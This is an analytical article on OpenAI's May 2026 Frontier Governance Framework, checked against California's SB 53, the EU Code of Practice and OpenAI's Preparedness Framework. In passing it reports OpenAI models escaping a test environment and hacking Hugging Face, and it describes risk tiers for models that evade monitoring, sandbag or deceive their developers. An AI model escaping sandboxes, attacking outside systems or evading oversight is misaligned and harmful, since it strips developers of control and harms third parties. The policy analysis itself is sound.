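# OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

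## What California and the EU require, and how OpenAI came to write the framework

The Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) is a 20-page document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how it assesses and limits the most serious risks from its most capable AI models. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 and assigns it different legal roles in California and the European Union. In California, it is OpenAI's "frontier AI framework", the safety document that the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow. In the European Union, it is the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, a fuller document that the company must provide under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

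Within the OpenAI group, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. OpenAI also kept in force the Preparedness Framework (PF), its own safety policy since December 2023. When it announced the FGF, OpenAI (2026) called the PF the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, and described the FGF as applying the relevant parts of the PF to specific regulatory obligations.

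### SB 53

The law applies to few companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on this group. Smaller frontier developers must write a shorter report on each model and still report incidents.

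The central term is "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The cyberattack clause therefore does not cover a human hacker who uses a model as a tool and supervises its work.

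A large developer must publish a framework on its website that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
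5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. revising the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs fresh disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance to make sure that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight.

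The developer has to describe its approach to each of these, but it is largely free to choose that approach. SB 53 sets no capability threshold at which a developer must hold a model back, and prescribes no particular safeguard. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* lists a ban on unsafe deployment, a mandatory independent audit and a dedicated regulator among the law's omissions. All three had been in SB 1047, the predecessor bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 gets its force from requiring the developer to comply with whatever it has published. How much of a framework the state can enforce therefore depends on the wording, because it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a vague promise than a precise one.

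The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this information in a system card, the technical report that developers usually release alongside a model. It must send summaries of risk from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, and the public has no right to see them. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep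 the full text for five years.

Incident reporting has two clocks. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
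- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A serious event can fall outside all four kinds. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays reporting by Politico, California's disclosure rules did not cover the episode, and OpenAI revealed it without being legally required to. A break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage cannot qualify under the first three kinds, and the fourth has conditions of its own.

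SB 53 also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a civil penalty for large developers of up to $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a failure to follow their frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists amendments that weakened earlier drafts by reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million and limiting some incident categories to events that cause actual harm.

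### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, and it places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* describes the Code as a non-binding text written by independent specialists to help providers demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers may choose not to sign the Code and demonstrate compliance in other ways. When xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the European Commission (2025) noted that the company would have to show by "alternative adequate means" that it met the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

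Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, then identify the systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and put safety and security measures in place. It must also assign responsibility for this work within the company and report serious incidents. The FGF's headings follow much the same order. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. SB 53 has no counterpart to the harmful manipulation category.

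A provider must also prepare a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market, and must keep the report up to date. Jones Day (2025), a law firm, summarises the report as a detailed account of how the provider assesses and mitigates systemic risk. The provider's cybersecurity measures must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft throughout the model's life.

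The Code requires companies to publish less than California does. Companies send the full framework and the full Model Reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must publish only summaries, and only so far as these are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. SB 53 has no such condition and requires companies to publish the framework itself on their websites. The same document can therefore be the entire framework for California and a shortened version for the EU. Outside readers of the FGF cannot check what the fuller European document adds.

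The EU's obligations applied from 2 August 2025, but enforcement by the AI Office starts one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of new models, evaluate the models itself and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The fines are for breaches of the Act, and the Code matters because signatories have chosen it as their way to show that they comply with the Act.

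### From the European pledge to the FGF

The AI Office published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI announced the next day that it intended to sign. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported that OpenAI was the second leading AI company to do so, after France's Mistral AI. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made the company's signature conditional on formal approval of the current text by the AI Board, which brings together the member states. By 4 August the Commission's list of signatories included OpenAI.

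A week later OpenAI asked California to give that signature legal weight. Writing to Newsom on 11 August as the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant with its own requirements in either of two cases: the developer had signed a parallel framework such as the Code, or it had entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The agency he had in mind was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with which OpenAI had agreed to evaluate its models' national-security capabilities. (The letter dates the announcement on the Code to "last week", though it was a month old.)

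Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that national bodies could run tests that need sensitive information and security expertise no state has. He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from any that burdened their American rivals. His letter did not mention SB 53, which the legislature was then considering. The next day, OpenAI (2025) repeated the request in a post and warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety.

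nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay on the letter, called the proposal regulatory arbitrage and saw SB 53's core mechanisms as its target. Lehane was right that the two regimes overlap, and the FGF, a single text for both, is fair evidence of it. His remedy had a plain defect all the same. A signature is a promise to comply, and California would have had no power of its own to check whether OpenAI kept a promise it had made to Brussels. Nor could the AI Office have enforced the underlying obligations before August 2026.

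Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the final law included very little of what Lehane had asked for. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers may follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. This option applies only to incident reporting, and foreign codes do not qualify.

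Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 differ. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counted OpenAI and Meta as soft supporters who worried about a patchwork of state laws. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not back the bill until Newsom had signed it. Its headline, that OpenAI "once fought" the law, better describes the company's strong opposition to SB 1047. The best evidence of OpenAI's position on SB 53 is its August 2025 letter, which sought a way to satisfy state rules by complying with other regimes. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to extend the law to models still in training.

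SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions to follow (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). OpenAI published the FGF almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before the EU's enforcement powers began. OpenAI said it wanted to explain how its safety and security practices align with emerging legal requirements, but it did not explain the timing in its announcement.

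### Which framework applied from January to May 2026?

From 1 January, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish and follow a framework covering the law's ten matters. OpenAI had already published the PF, and in December 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed OpenAI among twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy. But the PF predated the statute, and being public did not by itself make it the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic had named a separate compliance framework for SB 53 before the law took effect.

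The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a dispute in February over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the PF and argued that California law now made the PF's commitments binding. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI contested the group's reading of the PF's wording. In the statements Nolan reports, it did not argue that the PF was the wrong document, which would have been a simpler defence if it were available. This silence suggests that the PF was the relevant document, but it does not establish it, because a company may have reasons to defend its safety policy on the merits whatever the policy's legal status.

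The documents of 28 May do not identify the text that served as OpenAI's SB 53 framework before then. OpenAI writes in the FGF, in the present tense, that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework", and names no predecessor. It counts its yearly reviews from the date SB 53 took effect, which fits a duty that had applied since January. No source found for this period has OpenAI naming its SB 53 framework.

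If the PF was the SB 53 framework, its promises were enforceable in California until the FGF replaced it, and the replacement was very probably a material modification for which OpenAI had to publish a justification within 30 days. The May announcement explains what the FGF is for, but does not present it as a replacement for an earlier statutory framework. If the PF was not the SB 53 framework, the Midas Project's complaint rested on the wrong document, and OpenAI would need to point to another published document that met the law's requirements from 1 January.

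## What the framework commits OpenAI to, checked against the two laws

California can hold OpenAI to the FGF as written, so its exact wording matters. The state's Attorney General can enforce commitments that use "will" or "is not deployed unless", but "may", "as appropriate" and "holistic judgment" leave the matter to OpenAI. For the EU, the unpublished framework may contain what the public summary leaves out. Neither regulator is known to have issued a finding on the FGF, so any verdict on it is, for now, an interpretation of the text.

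### Scope and internal use

The FGF covers frontier models under SB 53 and general-purpose models with systemic risk under EU law, and it uses "systemic risk" to refer to both the California and EU concepts. OpenAI applies its processes to covered models it has released to outside users. It applies them to internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model evades oversight.

Both laws cover more than that. California requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and gives the circumvention of oversight as one example. OpenAI covers only that example, and only in certain cases, which it does not specify. Its sentence would not cover the risk of an employee misusing an unreleased model to work on a biological weapon. California also receives summaries only of the internal-use assessments that a developer makes, so a narrow scope could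 reduce what the state learns. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) covers development, sale and use, including a company's own use.

OpenAI may now do more than the FGF requires. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment. The FGF does not require either practice, so OpenAI could drop both without amending it.

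### Identifying and analysing the risks

Under the Code, a signatory is asked to list the risks a model might pose, starting from broad types such as risks to public health and fundamental rights, and to add the four it must always consider. OpenAI reports "a variety of structured processes" for this and arrives at exactly those four. Its descriptions of cyber risk and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk follow the Code almost word for word, and its description of loss of control adds crimes listed in SB 53. OpenAI doesn't name any risk that it considered but left out.

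SB 53's threshold is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, but OpenAI's framework says "greater than 50 fatalities" and omits serious injuries. This may exclude nothing, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example of severe harm, and the statute's definition determines OpenAI's duties under California law anyway. Still, OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with the statute and could have copied its central definition.

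The Code requires an estimate of probability and severity for each identified risk. OpenAI makes these estimates for three of its four categories. It says it is "still in the early stages" on the fourth, harmful manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing beforehand. The Code requires monitoring in addition to the estimate, though OpenAI's argument has some merit because an influence operation depends on accounts and audiences that a laboratory test does not reproduce.

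The framework is also weak on timing. It says that OpenAI's assessments "may take place" throughout a model's life, whereas the Code requires continuous assessment. The commitment is firmer just before deployment, when every covered model undergoes a set of evaluations with score thresholds fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached the next tier. If the score is high, OpenAI weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, before reaching a "holistic judgment".

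OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more capability. OpenAI also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again.

### The three tiers

The FGF sorts capabilities in each of three areas into three tiers. In the summary below, a "zero-day exploit" is a way of attacking a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and a "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

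| Area | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Offers help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known attack methods | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
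| CBRN | Gives minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks, and can reliably evade detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade control without reliable detection |

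The cyber and biological tiers are among the most precise parts of the FGF, because they describe things a tester could try to demonstrate. CBRN Tier 2 also compares the model's help with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, the bar would rise as ordinary AI tools improved.

The framework sets no comparable thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons, although both laws name them. Tier 2 covers only biological and chemical threats, and the example in Tier 3 is biological. OpenAI points out that much nuclear knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to obtain, and it promises further research.

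The loss-of-control tiers are less settled. OpenAI calls them exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", yet none of the three descriptions mentions self-improvement or AI research, so the tiers omit the area that OpenAI treats as established. Tiers 2 and 3 also require both skill and stealth. The FGF has no rule for a model that meets only half of Tier 2 because it works at expert level but cannot hide from monitoring.

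Harmful manipulation has no tiers, although the paragraph under that heading refers to "this risk tier". SB 53 does not cover this risk, so the omission is not a problem in California. The Code, however, requires tiers for its four specified risks, including manipulation, so the public text clearly falls short of it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", so the unpublished version is unlikely to contain a finished set of tiers. OpenAI had already moved persuasion out of the PF a year earlier, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations.

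The FGF does not list safeguards for each tier, so a finding that a model has reached Tier 3 triggers no named measure. The Code requires a framework to outline the safeguards each tier would need, and to estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The FGF omits this estimate too.

The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and OpenAI may no longer have one for cyber offence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, places its model Astra at Critical, the PF's upper level, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is very close to the FGF's Tier 3, which is the highest tier. However, OpenAI made the designation under the PF, not the FGF, and it may have added a tier to the version of the FGF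 that the AI Office holds.

### The decision to deploy

The FGF's strongest rule concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk exceeds acceptable levels, the model "is not deployed unless" further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI has made this promise to California even though SB 53 does not require such a rule.

OpenAI does not set a level of risk that counts as "acceptable". It considers the scale and probability of harm, whether the safeguards are sufficient for the risk, which tier the model has reached, and "appropriate safety margins". A Tier 3 model could still pass. The Attorney General could show a breach if OpenAI deployed a model that its own assessment had found unacceptable or skipped the evaluations, but it would be much harder to show that the assessment should have reached a different conclusion.

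The rule also covers only deployment, which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party. The Code bars a signatory from continuing to develop or use a model unless the risks are acceptable. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that a model with unacceptable risk cannot be approved, but the FGF never states this explicitly.

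OpenAI commits to recording why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. This commitment closely follows the Code, and the record would let a later reviewer test OpenAI's reasons. The FGF does not identify who decides whether the risks are acceptable. It mentions recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body that reviews risk assessments, and refers readers to an appendix of the PF for more detail. It is an open question whether this reference makes the appendix enforceable in California.

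### Safeguards, security and outside experts

OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" but names few. Its examples are mostly ways to detect when a model needs more protection, such as automated classifiers, human review and threat intelligence. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand deliberate attack, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). OpenAI says it assesses how well its safeguards work, but it sets no standard for how robust they must be.

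The framework covers the security of model weights in much more detail. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and its access controls include multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person. It screens staff and runs models in isolated environments (sandboxes) with restricted outgoing connections. It also cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, both standard forms of outside security assurance. An investigator could check these factual statements, which provide the description of security practices that SB 53 requires.

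The Code also calls for a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers a company means to withstand. One type it describes is a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The FGF does not specify any attackers, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI built its defences against criminals or states. The Code calls for companies to check access authorisations at least every six months, while OpenAI offers "regular review". After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

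The FGF says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from independent evaluators and other specialists, which leaves consulting them optional. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches the use of third parties, and a discretionary approach arguably satisfies that. The Code has stricter requirements, which the FGF does not include. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, the company must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

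### Incidents

OpenAI maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. The FGF outlines the process. Staff detect a possible incident through monitoring, user feedback or outside notice, judge its severity, investigate the cause and contain the damage. They then determine whether the law requires a report. If it does, OpenAI "will gather relevant information" and report "within the required deadlines". This is a firm commitment, but only to what the law already requires, and the FGF does not give the deadlines or the severity levels.

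The deadlines differ a good deal between the two regimes. Against California's 15 days, or 24 hours where lives are in imminent danger, the Code sets four limits for an initial report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights;
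- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

Follow-up reports are due at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The five-day category does not require an injury or a billion-dollar loss, so it can include attacks that SB 53 does not cover.

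### Model reports and the six-monthly review

OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and the transparency report required by California's SB 53 as the same document, though they have different readers and contents. For example, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which SB 53 does not require. OpenAI also says it publishes details in system cards when a model launches.

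The framework has a gap under California's SB 53, which requires it to describe how a developer decides that a model has been modified substantially enough to need new disclosures. OpenAI gives criteria for updating its Model Reports, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. One could read these criteria as covering California too, since OpenAI equates its EU and California reports, but the framework never defines a substantial modification.

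For its most capable models, OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the Model Report once every six months. The Code starts from the opposite default: the company must supply an updated report at least every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI lists three grounds for making no update, each modelled on an exception in the Code:

1. the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
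2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
3. the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

A hypothetical example shows where the texts differ. Suppose OpenAI delivers the report on a model called M on 1 March 2027, so the review is due on 1 September. In June, OpenAI gives M access to users' email accounts. M's test scores stay the same, and OpenAI reasonably concludes that the new access has not undermined its case for M's safety.

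The first ground lets OpenAI decide on 1 September that no update is necessary, because M's capabilities have not changed. The Code's exception also depends on propensities (how a model tends to behave) and affordances (what it has access to), and it does not contain the word "materially". M's affordances changed in June, so on the natural reading of the Code an updated report is due.

The second ground could apply by itself. If on 1 September OpenAI plans to launch a more capable model on 25 September, both texts excuse it from the update. If the launch then slips to 10 November, OpenAI has still satisfied the FGF, because the FGF's exception depends only on OpenAI's plans. The Code's exception requires that the company "will place" the new model on the market in less than a month, which OpenAI would not have done.

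M does not qualify on the third ground under either text if it clearly outscored OpenAI's earlier models. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an already accepted reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm.

OpenAI's looser wording does not change its obligations to the AI Office. The wording may even have created a duty in California, where no statute requires a review every six months. Missing a promised review could violate SB 53, unless a court read the passage as applying only to the EU.

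### Who is responsible, and who can change the text

The division between OpenAI OpCo in California and OpenAI Ireland in the EU extends to oversight. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", but OpenAI names no equivalent body for OpCo. It also doesn't explain what the Irish directors could do if they disagreed with the American leadership about a model. The Code also calls for companies to assign responsibility for managing risk, monitoring that work and providing independent assurance. Under the Code, a company meets this duty if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. The FGF assigns none of these roles to a named officer.

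Those who may propose changes to the FGF include the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board "for oversight". The passage is headed "Update and approval process", but it gives nobody the power to approve or reject a change. Under the Code, a framework should explain how the company confirms an update, which means obtaining the approvals its own rules require.

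The publication rule is clearer and commits OpenAI to publishing material changes and their justifications within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. OpenAI will also assess the framework at least every 12 months from the "Effective Dates" of the two regimes, so the first California assessment is due by 1 January 2027. Under the Code, the 12 months run from a model's release, and a company must assess its framework sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident. For the EU only, OpenAI promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan if an assessment finds that it has not followed the framework.

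### Duty by duty

In the table, "specific" means the FGF contains a measure, number or rule that an outsider could check. "General" means the FGF addresses the duty but leaves the method or standard open. For duties under the Code, "missing" means missing from the public summary.

| Duty | Law | In the FGF | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use recognised standards | SB 53 | General | Names ISO 42001 and a US government framework, but not what it takes from them |
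| Thresholds for cyber, biological and chemical risk | Both | Specific | Three described tiers |
| Thresholds for loss of control | Both | General | Mostly exploratory |
| Thresholds for nuclear and radiological risk | Both | Missing | Research promised |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | Code | Missing | Monitoring preferred |
| Safeguards for each tier | Code | Missing | Only "appropriate" mitigations |
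| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | Code | Missing | No estimate |
| Review before deployment | Both | Specific | Evaluations and a bar on deployment |
| Criteria for acceptable risk | Code | General | No stated level |
| Risk from internal use | Both | General | "In some cases" |
| Outside evaluation | Both | General | "May" |
| Security of model weights | Both | Specific | Named controls |
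| Attackers to defend against | Code | Missing | No Security Goal |
| Incident response | Both | General | Outline only |
| Test for substantially modified models | SB 53 | Missing | Update criteria only for EU models |
| Six-monthly report update | Code | Specific | Three grounds, two looser than the Code's |
| Internal governance | Both | General | Few roles assigned |
| Publication of framework changes | Both | Specific | 30 days, with reasons |

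## How it differs from the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework before either law applied to the company, to decide for itself when a model was dangerous enough to need special protection. The first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, graded models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy.

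OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and that version was in force when the Frontier Governance Framework appeared. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

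The PF also has five "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. The categories are autonomous action over long periods, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

### Reaction to the 2025 rewrite

OpenAI presented the rewrite as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Much of the criticism concerned what OpenAI had removed. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with the removal of mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the PF's definition of severe harm and often needed societal solutions.

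The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected that reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society had to deal with much of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. He pointed to the 2023 definition of Critical persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model could plausibly cause harm that is severe by any definition.

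Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. The text largely supports him. Fine-tuning does not appear in the PF's twelve-item change log. According to a footnote, fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Testers should still fine-tune a model if outsiders will be able to do so, for example because OpenAI plans to release its weights.

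Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that he was only "moderately worried" about the thresholds, chiefly the cyber ones, but that the Preparedness Framework "isn't much of a commitment". He also noted that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. This gap became important when OpenAI built a Critical model the following year.

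### The two texts side by side

| Matter | PF (April 2025) | FGF (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of "thousands of people", or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage | Includes "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in damage from one incident |
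| Capability thresholds | High and Critical in each tracked category | Three tiers in each area except manipulation |
| Safeguards triggered | Listed for each threshold | "Appropriate" measures, none tied to a tier |
| Limits on development | At Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit limit |
| Internal deployment | Includes major new agents that only OpenAI uses | "In some cases", for evasion of oversight |
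| A competitor releases a risky model | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on three conditions | No rule |
| Who decides | The CEO or the CEO's delegate; the board may reverse the decision | Refers to the PF |
| Freedom to revise | Leadership decides; yearly review | Legal department runs the process; yearly assessment; published reasons for material changes |

The two frameworks also differ in which models they cover. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet the legal definitions, which include California's computing threshold, while coverage under the Preparedness Framework is based on capability and can include a smaller model with an unexpected jump in ability.

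### Do Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical?

OpenAI does not explain in the FGF how its tiers relate to the PF's levels. For cyber offence, the wording answers the question.

| | PF | FGF |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | **High:** "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | **Tier 2:** "substantial capability uplift to small organizations by removing existing bottlenecks" |
| Ways to reach it | Automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The same two, in the same words |
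| Upper level | **Critical:** with tools, develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" from a high-level goal | **Tier 3:** the same two, in the same words |

Tier 3 is therefore equivalent to Critical. Tier 2 differs from High only in its reference to small organisations. Read literally, that reference could exclude a model that helps only well-funded attackers, but a model that automates whole attacks would almost certainly help small groups too. The biological and chemical definitions match just as closely.

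The Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) has no equivalent to the Preparedness Framework (PF) levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the PF's High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that could do all of OpenAI's research would be Critical under the PF, but would reach the FGF's upper loss-of-control tiers only if it could also evade monitoring.

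The FGF's figures for severe harm are much lower than the PF's, with a dollar figure at least a hundred times smaller. The effect is limited because the frameworks share definitions, so a model needs the same cyber or biological skills to reach the upper tiers in both. The lower figures could still affect the decision to deploy, because OpenAI promises in the FGF to withhold a model with unacceptable residual risk at any tier, whereas the PF's required safeguards start at High.

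### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

At the High level, the Preparedness Framework requires a listed set of security controls in all three categories. For biological and cyber capabilities, OpenAI must also have safeguards against malicious users before it releases the model. For cyber capabilities, it must also have safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. The Frontier Governance Framework does not tie any such measures to Tier 2.

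The PF is firmer about procedure than about particular safeguards. OpenAI must identify the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether they work and what result is good enough. A Safeguards Report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI describes the PF's long lists of possible safeguards against misuse and misalignment as illustrative, and uses the words "we will require" only for the security controls. The FGF promises a written justification for accepting a risk but does not include the PF's intermediate steps.

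### The halt clause and GPT-6 Astra

The sharpest difference is that the Frontier Governance Framework omits the Preparedness Framework's requirement to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Preparedness Framework applies this requirement in all three of its tracked categories.

The clause requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards before resuming development, although the PF separately requires it to "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. The clause appears in a column of "guidelines", and OpenAI does not have to publish the standard. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the PF again before any model reached Critical.

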